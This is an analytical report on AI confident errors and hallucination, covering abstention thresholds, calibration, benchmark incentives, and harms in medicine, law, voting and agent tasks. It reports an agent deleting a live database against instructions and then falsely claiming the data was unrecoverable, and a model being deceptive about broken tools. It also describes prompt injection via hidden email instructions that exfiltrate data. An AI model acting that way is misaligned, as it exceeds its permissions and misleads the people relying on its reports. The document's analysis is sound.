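OpenAI also tested Dots, its always-on agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra and read a user's email. Each of 100 simulated runs delivered 500 emails, 166 of them attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded. With only 100 runs, the true share of runs in which an attack succeeds could still be as high as about 3%. In the runs that OpenAI inspected, the agents often flagged suspicious requests and asked the user before acting.

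Some defences limit the damage instead of relying on the model to recognise an attack. When GPT-5 had read from a connected service such as an email account, OpenAI switched its browsing to stored copies of web pages. This prevented an instruction hidden in an email from making the model send email contents to an outside site through a live web request.

These tests mostly count harmful actions, such as data theft and unauthorised payments, and don't measure how often a false page leads to a false answer. A page that gives the wrong date for a treaty contains no malicious instruction, so a model could score perfectly on injection tests and still repeat the date. The closest test in the GPT-6 Astra card gave Dots misleading notifications that encouraged unsupported conclusions or inappropriate actions, and checked whether the agents examined the underlying evidence. They made no such mistakes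 in 151 tasks. But if the false page is the only evidence the model can find, examining it won't reveal the error, and the wrong answer will cite a real source.

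## When should a sign of error stop the answer instead of changing it?

A sign of error should stop the answer when the system has no better answer and a wrong one would do more harm than none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A perfect detector could have rejected all three dates without being able to supply the right one, because ruling out an answer usually leaves many others. To withhold an answer, the system only needs to reject it, which is why Liu's medical probe was useful for choosing which questions to answer after 29 attempts at steering had failed.

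### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer is worth −c. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c)

on average. This is greater than 0, the value of no answer, when

p > c/(1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, c is 1 and the system should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, c is 9 and the threshold rises to 90%. Someone settling a bet about a film's release date might accept a 50% threshold, but a lawyer filing a citation would want at least 90%.

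The rule depends on the true chance of being right, which an overconfident model overestimates. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in each of 100 answers, but only 70 are right. Under the rule with c = 9, it answers every question, and its expected total score based on its stated confidence is 95 − 5 × 9 = 50. Its actual score is 70 − 30 × 9 = −200, while declining every question would have scored 0. With c = 1, the same overconfidence does no damage, because 70% is still above the threshold.

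One remedy is to check the model's stated confidence against labelled questions and replace its 95% with 70%. This prevents the loss, but if the model gives 95% for every question, the corrected figure is always 70%, and with c = 9 the system never answers. To answer some questions and decline others, the system needs a score that ranks right answers above wrong ones.

### Trading coverage for accuracy

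Selective prediction means answering only when a confidence score passes a cut-off. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If the score tends to rank correct answers above wrong ones, raising the cut-off lowers both coverage and selective risk.

Suppose a score divides 1,000 answers into three groups. The top group has 500 answers, of which 95% are right. The middle group has 300, of which 80% are right, and the bottom group has 200, of which 40% are right.

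| Groups answered | Coverage | Selective risk | Right answers withheld | Total score, c = 1 | Total score, c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 100% | 20.5% | 0 | 590 | −1,050 |
| Top and middle | 80% | 10.6% | 80 | 630 | −50 |
| Top only | 50% | 5.0% | 320 | 450 | 250 |

The best cut-off depends on how much harm an error does. The system should answer the top two groups when c = 1 (a 50% threshold), but only the top group when c = 9 (a 90% threshold). The stricter threshold withholds 320 right answers to avoid 180 wrong ones.

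It also leaves 25 wrong answers in the top group. These are the confident errors, and a higher cut-off removes them only if they score below the right answers around them. Errors that come from a strong false association, like the claim that Obama was born in Chicago, often score at least as high as those right answers.

### What does a conformal guarantee cover?

Conformal methods choose the cut-off from labelled examples and guarantee an error rate. Suppose a hospital has 99 past multiple-choice questions, each with four options and a known answer. For each question, it records the probability that the model gave to the right option. It then sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and uses the 90th, say 0.15, as the cut-off. For a new question, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If only one option remains, it gives that answer. Otherwise it declines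 or passes the shortlist to a doctor.

The shortlist contains the right option at least 90% of the time. If the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, its right option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90. This holds even if the model isn't calibrated, but a model with poor confidence scores produces longer shortlists and declines more often.

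The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the old and new questions arrived carries no information. This assumption fails if the hospital starts admitting a different kind of patient or the developer updates the model. It can also fail when users ask about different subjects. A cut-off chosen on obscure subjects could be too lenient for famous ones, where Cheang and colleagues found a larger share of hard-to-detect errors.

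Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all questions, including those the system declines. If only a third of questions leave a single option, all the failures could in principle fall in that third, and 30% of the answers users see would then be wrong.

Another version limits the share of questions that receive a wrong answer. With 999 labelled questions and a limit of 5%, the system uses the lowest cut-off at which no more than 49 of them would get a wrong answer. This is closer to what a user cares about, but the total still includes declined questions, so a system that answers half of all questions could be wrong in 10% of its answers and stay within the limit.

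### Why do models guess?

Kalai and colleagues attribute models' errors partly to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. They don't think a finished system has to make such errors, since a program that answered from a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never invent a birthday.

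Kalai and colleagues attribute models' continued guessing to the way developers test them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". In the formula above, that sets c to 0, so the threshold is also 0 and any guess with some chance of being right beats declining. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore one that has the same knowledge but sometimes declines. They found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its scoring guide an admission of ignorance might still rank below a fair answer with invented details.

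Web search reduces errors but doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still scores better than admitting ignorance whenever the search finds nothing useful. Reinforcement learning with an answer key probably creates the same incentive, because admitting ignorance scores no higher than a wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question of existing benchmarks and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This penalty is the earlier formula solved for c. A threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. (For 75% they print a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) A single model can then do well at every threshold by declining to answer more often when the threshold is higher. If the penalty is hidden, the model has to guess how cautious to be.

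The mathematical point about scoring is simple and hard to dispute. The claim that benchmarks keep models guessing is less certain, because it rests on the incentive rather than on an experiment that changes the scoring and measures the effect on a trained model. Better scoring also can't remove every confident error, since a model that assigns 95% confidence to a falsehood will still answer when the threshold for answering is 90%.

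### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. One such reward combines correctness with the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from the outcome. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and receives

reward = y − (q − y)²

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Take the overconfident model again, which states 95% and is right 70% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95², or about 0.27. If it stated 70%, the penalty would be 0.21, and no other fixed figure would give a lower one.

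The reward also favours a model that can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Suppose half of those answers have a 95% chance of being right and half have a 45% chance. If the model states 95% for the first half and 45% for the second, its average penalty falls to about 0.15. The model still has a reason to give its best answer, because the expected reward for honest confidence is p², where p is the chance that the answer is right.

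In 2025, Damani and colleagues trained models with a reward of this form and reported much better calibration with no loss of accuracy. A system can then use a different threshold for each task without retraining the model. The result may not hold for questions unlike those in training, so anyone who relies on the model's stated confidence should check it on their own cases.

Rewarding admissions of failure also seems to work. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking this way, and it was deceptive about broken tools much less often than o3, though the models differ in other ways too.

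### How often do leading models guess?

The company Artificial Analysis tests models on factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis says the current version has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November 2026 "hallucination rates" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

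These are not the shares of all answers that were wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Right answers don't appear in the formula. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. The company also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, the published figures imply this breakdown:

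| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Fable has a higher rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers because it is more accurate. GPT-6.2 Astra is second to Fable in accuracy, so its 59% rate corresponds to between 12% and 20% of all answers.

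The rate can rise when a model improves. Fable's figures work out to 790 right answers, 120 wrong ones and 90 others per 1,000 questions. If it also answered ten of those 90 correctly, its rate would rise from 57% to 60% with no new mistakes. A low rate isn't evidence of knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates at 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%.

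"Guessing" is also a loose description of the wrong answers that the test counts. Some are guesses, but others may come from false associations that the model has learned, and uncertainty can't lead a model to decline a question when it isn't uncertain.

The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so c = 1, and Fable leads with 67. With c = 9, both Gemini models would overtake Fable and Opus, though a model told of the heavier penalty might decline to answer more often.

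Rates have changed quickly between models. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest rise in accuracy. VentureBeat reports 88% and 85% for two older Google models. The October revision removed the easiest questions and added new ones, so older figures aren't strictly comparable, but the revision is unlikely to explain a fall from above 80% to 4%. Developers can evidently make their models decline to answer much more often. But the improvement isn't steady. On the revised test, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor.

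The incentives in the company's overall index have changed too. The version launched in January 2026 weighted accuracy and avoiding hallucinations equally, at 6.25% each. The October version weights accuracy at 10% and avoiding hallucinations at 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A developer still gains from a model that declines when unsure, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, but right answers now count for relatively more.

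Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI's own hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra was 4.2% and later 2%. These figures don't contradict the 51% from Artificial Analysis, because the two tests measure different quantities under the same name.

### Recognising an impossible question and answering it

A model may answer a question even when its hidden states show that no answer exists. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) studied this with questions such as the value of cot(−540°), which doesn't exist because calculating it means dividing by zero, and the code `(1).startswith("1")`, which fails because it uses a text function on a number.

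In models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, one direction in the hidden states separated impossible questions from answerable ones before the model began its reply. The models still often answered the impossible ones. A different direction controls their refusal of harmful requests. The two directions were nearly at right angles, so a strong sign that a question is impossible does little to trigger a refusal. They were already arranged this way at the end of pretraining. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* found a similar gap between detection and control for invented entities.

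Steering along the recognition direction made the models treat the impossible questions as invalid more or less often, depending on which way they were steered. The effect grew with the strength of the steering and didn't appear with random directions. Most attempts to steer models towards right answers failed, as described earlier. The difference makes sense because correcting an answer requires the right content, which may differ for every question, whereas stopping an answer only requires a similar response each time.

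But these questions are impossible because of their form, and the model can detect the flaw in the text. A request for a court case on a real treaty has no such flaw, even if no suitable case exists, so the signal would probably have been much weaker for the Varghese citation.

### The cost of declining too often

The threshold of c/(1 + c) assumes that no answer is worth 0. In practice, declining can waste a user's time, delay a decision or create work for someone else. If it costs *k*, the system should answer when

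p > (c − k)/(1 + c)

Delay lowers the threshold less when errors are more serious. With c = 9 and k = 0.5, the threshold drops from 90% to 85%. With c = 1 and the same k, it drops from 50% to 25%.

Whether declining helps also depends on what the user does next. Suppose a system declines a question that it has a 70% chance of getting right, and the user turns to a website that is right 60% of the time. With c = 9, the system's answer is worth −2 on average and the website's is worth −3, so declining leaves the user worse off, even though the system's answer was well below the 90% threshold. If a specialist who is right 99% of the time takes over instead, declining is clearly better, as long as the specialist has time. At the strictest setting in the selective prediction example, somebody would have to review 500 of every 1,000 questions.

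If a model refuses often, users may also stop treating its refusals as warnings. In that example, 320 of the 500 withheld answers were right. A user who discovers this may start to ignore refusals or press the model for a guess.

A system can often give a less specific answer instead of none. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which is much more likely to be right. In the Mata case, a model might have told the lawyer what the Montreal Convention says about deadlines and added that it couldn't confirm a case on bankruptcy. That explanation would have needed its own check, but it would have given the lawyer something to work from without inventing a precedent.

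## Which confident errors cost the most?

The worst confident errors cause serious, irreversible harm and go unnoticed until someone has acted on them. Error rates don't capture this, because a benchmark scores a wrong film release date and a wrong court filing deadline both as zero, even though only the wrong deadline can lose someone a case.

Five questions help to separate cheap errors from expensive ones:

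1. How large is the loss if someone acts on the error?
2. Can anyone undo it?
3. Will anyone notice in time?
4. How many people receive the same error?
5. Do later steps build on it?

By the first four tests, the Varghese citation was fairly harmless. It could have helped win a motion, but it affected only one lawsuit, and a court can disregard a bad citation. The airline's lawyers also looked for the case and couldn't find it. Most of the damage came later. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers who had cited them filed text that ChatGPT had also made up. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem when the airline first raised it.

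A rough formula shows how the tests combine:

expected cost = N × p × (d × r + (1 − d) × L)

Here *N* is the number of people who receive an answer, *p* the chance that it is wrong, *d* the chance that someone notices the error in time, *r* the work needed to correct it then, and *L* the loss if nobody notices in time. Suppose 100 people get an answer that is wrong 10% of the time. Each error caught takes an hour to correct, and each error missed leads to a loss of 200 hours. If people catch 90% of the errors, the total is 209 hours. If they catch only half, it is 1,005 hours, even though the model is just as accurate. When later steps build on an error, *r* and *L* both grow until someone notices.

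Confident errors are harmful mainly because they lower *d*. The formula also helps set the penalty for a wrong answer in the previous section's threshold, since an error that people usually catch deserves a smaller penalty than one they usually miss.

### Medicine

In a 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patients' records, in a seven-hospital health system. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool generated 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters. The researchers built an AI detector that split each summary into single claims and looked for invented ones. In the 671 summaries they hadn't used to develop or validate the detector, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims, or about seven per summary.

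That rate is imprecise because the researchers validated the detector on only five summaries, where it disagreed with physicians about roughly nine of 295 claims. If it errs at the same rate elsewhere, and always in the same direction, the true share of invented claims could be from about 9% to 15%. The rate also doesn't measure how much harm the inventions could do, since an invented penicillin allergy and a wrong time of admission would each count as one claim.

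Omissions are harder to measure. The tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat each other a great deal, so this figure doesn't measure the share of facts missed, though Yesil Science describes it as ignoring more than 94% of the record. The low figure is still concerning, because a fact that appears only in an unused note can't reach the summary. The summaries were also unstable. When the tool summarized the same record twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs, so what a doctor learns about a patient depends partly on which version the tool produces.

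Doctors make mistakes in discharge summaries too. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones* describes a comparison on 100 hospital stays. The models' summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies, but the physicians' were just as likely to contain invented details, and reviewers had no overall preference. Some of the details physicians seemed to invent may have been true but missing from the notes. The harm from using an AI summary therefore depends on how much worse it is than the summary it replaces, and Bodanki and colleagues' 11.79% comes without a comparable figure for physicians.

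By the five tests, an error in a medical summary can do great harm. It can cause a death, which is irreversible. Each patient gets a different error, so no single one spreads to thousands of people, but an error can persist in one patient's record. A doctor who reads the invented penicillin allergy may copy it into the next note, and later doctors may then avoid the best drug for years.

Patients who ask a chatbot directly have even less protection. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Scott Winters sued OpenAI in July 2026. Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. The lawsuit alone doesn't establish what ChatGPT wrote or whether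 earlier treatment would have changed the outcome.

If the allegation is true, the error was an especially dangerous kind. Doctors often catch false alarms because worried patients go to see them, but a falsely reassured patient doesn't make an appointment or get tested, so the first sign that the answer was wrong may be the emergency itself.

### Law

In November 2026, Rose (2026) reported in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, had cited a case that does not exist. A senior Crown prosecutor, Ravinder Dhillon, had referred three times to a 2024 case called *R v J* in the record of a decision to continue prosecuting a child for rape. Dhillon told the court that the citation should have been to *R v JTB*, a 2009 House of Lords decision.

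The judges called the prosecutor's explanation of the citation "unsatisfactory" but decided that it made no difference to the outcome. The legal principles in the record were either undisputed or, in the court's view, correct, regardless of which case the prosecutor had cited. The judges didn't explain how *R v J* got into the record, so this may not have been an AI error. The case still shows why a false citation can do so little harm. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for one, and a court can set it aside and decide the legal point itself.

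In an earlier extradition appeal, the CPS admitted that AI had invented two of the cases it cited. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that the CPS first cited them in its grounds of opposition. A junior barrister then repeated them in a second document, and nobody spotted them when the court considered whether to let the appeal proceed. The barristers had dropped both cases by the time they wrote their main written argument in February 2026, but they didn't tell the court why. The judge found that the errors had no effect on the result, but that was partly luck, because the false cases had already been before the court at the earlier stage.

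Penalties in the United States have grown since the $5,000 penalty in the Mata case. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California attorney from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute. The judge also ordered the attorney to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs for relying on fictitious and inaccurate citations in three filings. The decision also affected the clients, who lost their lawyer in the middle of the case.

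The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinations in legal filings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 in 2026, with 117 cases so far in the fourth quarter. At that pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200, though recent cases probably take time to reach the database. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

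Even if the decline is real, it may overstate the improvement. A simple lookup exposes an invented case, but not a real case cited for the wrong holding. If better models invent fewer cases but still misread real ones, the count will fall faster than the number of errors.

People without lawyers account for many of the known cases. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases/False Citations (Confirmed or Suspected)*, provisionally classes 64% of 100 British entries as involving people or companies who represented themselves, and 18% as involving lawyers. Lee warns that the collection includes suspected and disputed cases, and that the figures don't show which group makes more errors. But people representing themselves often do worse on the third test, because they have no colleague to read the draft and may not know that a plausible citation needs checking. The first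 person to notice an error is therefore likely to be their opponent or the judge.

### Voting

The usual harm from a wrong answer about voting is one person's lost vote, which is less serious than a death or a lost lawsuit but can't be undone once the polls close. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that a voter who relies on an outdated source or another state's rules can miss a deadline or submit an incomplete application.

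de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models with web search in June 2026. They asked 20 questions for each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish, which produced 2,400 responses. Fifteen of the questions for each state were ordinary ones about matters such as registration and mail-in voting. Seven analysts graded the replies against answers that the researchers had compiled from official sources.

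| Ordinary questions, all six models | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |

The remaining answers were mostly incomplete or unclear. The report treats only the outdated and inaccurate answers as able to mislead voters seriously. That seems too generous, because it defines an incomplete answer as one where a voter who followed it "could hit a failure", such as a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. By that definition, up to 29% of the English answers could have led to somebody losing their vote.

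Meta's Muse Spark gave the election date as November 4, 2026. The election was on November 3, so a voter who trusted the answer would have arrived a day late.

GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete, and Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. Differences between models are approximate, because the researchers asked each question only once and had to collect Muse Spark's answers by hand. They also chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so error rates across the country may be lower. The models were much better at resisting well-known false claims about election fraud and similar controversies than at finding local deadlines. None of them endorsed such claims in more than 4% of English answers.

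Voters may also see different answers from those in this test. For five of the six models, de la Fuente and colleagues used interfaces meant for software developers, which may lack the election safeguards that companies build into their apps and websites. They also sent each question on its own, whereas real users add details and ask follow-up questions.

The fourth test, the number of people who receive the same error, matters more here than in medicine or law. Suppose election clerks and a chatbot both give wrong answers 6% of the time, and 10,000 people in one county ask when their mail ballots are due. If each clerk's mistakes are independent, the clerks misinform about 600 people. The chatbot tends to give everyone the same answer, so it may misinform almost nobody or almost everybody. The average number of people misinformed is the same, but 10,000 identical errors could more easily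 change the result of a close local race than 600 scattered ones. But a repeated error is easier to find, because an election official can ask the chatbot one question and learn what thousands of voters have read.

### Agents that act on a false belief

An agent, which carries out a task by issuing commands, can act on its own error before anyone has read it. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. By Gupta's reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent assumed it had worked and tried to move the files there one by one. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before, and Gupta lost almost all of them.

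The loss was small because the files were experiments, but the error fails three of the other tests. Nobody could undo it, nobody noticed it in time, and every later command depended on a folder that did not exist. Gupta identified the main fault as a missing check. If the agent had listed the folder's contents after trying to create it, it would have found nothing there.

The same month, an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and succeeded. The false claim could have done more harm than the deletion, because anyone who believed it would have given up on recoverable data.

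Both tools are old, and newer agents make fewer mistakes per step but work for much longer. If an agent has a 0.5% chance of adopting a false belief at each step, the chance of at least one in 40 steps is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. In 400 steps it is about 87%. Some of those beliefs won't matter, and the agent may correct others when a later command fails. The rest can do more damage the earlier they arise. A wrong assumption about a file's format can affect every later calculation if the agent makes it at step 3, but only the last step and the report if it makes it at step 399.

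The harm from a confident error also depends on whether the action can be undone. If an agent edits code in a system that keeps every earlier version, a person can restore the version from before the error, even after hundreds of bad edits. But a single payment or email to a customer may be impossible to take back. The most damaging step in a long task is therefore often the first irreversible one after the agent forms a false belief, and it may come long after the original error.

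### Do people notice?

Confident wording makes people less likely to question an answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with the system less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Confident errors include no such phrase, so readers don't get a warning that seems to help.

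Expertise only partly protects people from wrong advice. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right, but for only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was bad.

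Hospital staff reading AI summaries behaved similarly. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot on 100 admissions. Resident doctors, who are still in training, edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of the drafts by physicians. The senior physicians reviewing the notes then found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. The residents may have edited less partly because the AI drafts were better written. That polish is the problem, because it removes the awkward sentences that make a reader slow down. A second reader was still worth having, since the senior physicians did notice errors.

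In Bodanki and colleagues' survey, 45.9% of clinicians felt comfortable relying on the tool's output with little verification. The others may check more, but checking uses some of the time the tool is supposed to save. In a ten-week pilot at Stanford, each statement in an AI summary linked to the note it came from, which should make checking faster, but epocrates reports that the time savings were small (at most 2.9 minutes for five of seven physicians) and could have been due to chance.

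A doctor who does notice an AI system's error may also have a reason not to act on it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an experiment with mock juries by Michael Bernstein and colleagues. A radiologist missed a brain bleed in one case and a lung cancer in the other. Jurors sided with the patient more often if an AI system had flagged the problem than if it had agreed with the radiologist. When the AI had flagged it, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. The article doesn't give the percentages for when the AI agreed with the radiologist, so the size of the AI's effect is unclear. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned how often the system was wrong.

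In both mock cases the AI was right. A jury would rarely see the opposite case, where a doctor overrules a false alarm and the patient stays well, because nobody sues. So a doctor who overrules the AI risks a lawsuit and gets no reward for being right. Going along with a false alarm usually has no consequences for the doctor, though the patient may have an unnecessary scan. Bernstein worries that doctors will order more tests to protect themselves. Over time, this pressure could weaken the human check that hospitals rely on to catch the AI's mistakes.

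### When a check existed and nobody used it

In most of the cases above, an existing check could have caught the error. For British lawyers, these checks are well known. The 2025 judgment in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* lists authoritative sources, including the government's database of legislation and the National Archives' database of judgments. It also makes lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research responsible for checking it, just as they are for a trainee's work. The CPS accepted this responsibility in the extradition case. The Law Gazette reports that the CPS named AI as the possible immediate source of the error, but human failure to verify the cases as the "operative cause".

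Checking these answers also costs little. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project for comparing AI's work with court records. Voters can look up a deadline on their state's official website, and Gemini CLI could have listed the folder. These errors cause harm only because nobody checked, so a system that checks automatically could prevent many of them.

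Other errors reach people who cannot check them. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), the American Medical Association gives the example of a system that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician sees the recommendation but may be unable to verify what went into it. Legal and medical experts also warn of systems that sort patients by urgency and misjudge a case without the attending doctor knowing. Telling doctors to be more careful would not help when they never see the decision.

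The Association wants developers, vendors and sometimes hospitals to be liable in such cases. Liability would then fall on the organisations that can build a check, but the law doesn't always place it there. In an Alabama case over a death after a heart screening, the software's developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Leaving those decisions to doctors makes sense when they can test the software's conclusion, but much less sense when they can't see the data behind it.

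A check can also stop working after an error has spread. When the summary tool first wrongly lists a penicillin allergy, a doctor can find the mistake by reading the patient's notes, because none of them mentions an allergy. Once someone copies the allergy into a new note, a later doctor who checks carefully, or a detector that compares the next summary with the notes, will find a source for the false claim.

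## How should a check be chosen for a given task?

The best check for a task has the lowest expected loss. That loss includes errors that still reach the user, right answers that the check damages or withholds, and the cost of computing and human review. How the checks rank depends on how much harm an error does.

### Comparing systems by expected loss

For each system, the calculation is

expected loss = errors × L + withheld answers × k + computing + review

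Here *L* is the average loss from an error that reaches the user, and *k* is the loss from leaving a question unanswered. If a check turns a right answer into a wrong one, that counts as an error.

Take an illustrative example, in which all the rates and prices are invented. A system gives 10,000 answers, and 400 of them (4%) are wrong. Its operator has four options:

- Running no check leaves 400 errors and costs nothing.
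- A second pass with a 30% recovery rate and a 1% harm rate corrects 120 errors and spoils 96 right answers, which leaves 376 errors. At 1 cent an answer, it costs $100.
- A tool flags 80% of the errors and 3% of the right answers. People then review 320 wrong answers and 288 right ones, 608 in all, and 80 errors get through. The tool costs 2 cents an answer and each review costs $5, for a total of $3,240.
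- People review all 10,000 answers for $50,000.

If the reviewers resolve every case correctly, the expected losses are:

| Cost of one error | No check | Second pass | Tool and review | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | **$400** | $476 | $3,320 | $50,000 |
| $8 | $3,200 | **$3,108** | $3,880 | $50,000 |
| $100 | $40,000 | $37,700 | **$11,240** | $50,000 |
| $1,000 | $400,000 | $376,100 | $83,240 | **$50,000** |

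Running no check is cheapest when an error costs less than about $4. The second pass is cheapest from about $4 to about $11, the tool from about $11 to about $585, and full review above that.

The second pass has such a narrow range because it removes only 24 errors overall. That benefit disappears once a spoiled answer counts 1.25 times as much as a corrected one, according to a formula from Zhang that weights the two separately. The operator could instead spend the extra computation on a better first answer. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), checking only selected answers damaged fewer right ones than checking every answer. But on school mathematics, a longer first attempt was about as accurate as selective checking and used fewer tokens.

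The tool is the best choice over a wide range of *L*, so a rough estimate of *L* is often enough to choose it. The five tests in the previous section help with that estimate. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) put a price on a wrong medical diagnosis. They multiplied a typical malpractice payout of $500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, about 1 in 1,500, to get $333. They also state the price as about $1,000, and the two figures would lead to different choices in the example. Both are probably too low for a hospital that cares about its patients, because the method leaves out harm to people who never sue.

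### When reviewers make mistakes or aren't available

Real reviewers miss errors too. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for this case. Review has a lower expected loss than accepting an answer when

q < 1 − r − c/L

where *q* is the chance that the answer is right, *r* the chance that it is wrong after review, and *c* the cost of the review. Suppose reviewers leave 1% of answers wrong. The flagged answers are right only 47% of the time, so reviewing them still pays once an error costs about $10. The unflagged answers are already right 99.15% of the time, so reviewing them would add errors at any price. Reviewing everything would leave 100 errors, while the tool with review would leave 86. In practice, reviewers may make fewer mistakes on easy cases, which would make full review look better than this.

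If no reviewers are available, the system has to withhold all 608 flagged answers, including 288 correct ones. If each missing answer costs the user $20, the tool is a better choice than the second pass only when an error costs more than about $41.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) recommends measuring three rates when a cheap check decides which cases get an expensive one: how often the system accepts wrong answers, how often it rejects right ones, and how often it uses the expensive check. In the paper's example, if reviewers make no mistakes, the system accepts 20% of wrong answers, rejects no right ones, and sends 6.1% of cases to review. Without reviewers, it rejects 3% of right answers. Lowering the first two rates may require sending more cases to review.

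### Measuring what a reviewer does to the answers

A model's test score is a poor guide to how well it reviews another model's answers. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) compared two models that had each answered 803 of the same 1,000 questions correctly. Both then reviewed a third model's answers, of which 786 were right. Haiku 4.5 corrected 98 wrong answers but spoiled 122 right ones, lowering the total to 762. GPT-5.4-mini corrected 93 and spoiled 66, raising the total from 786 to 813.

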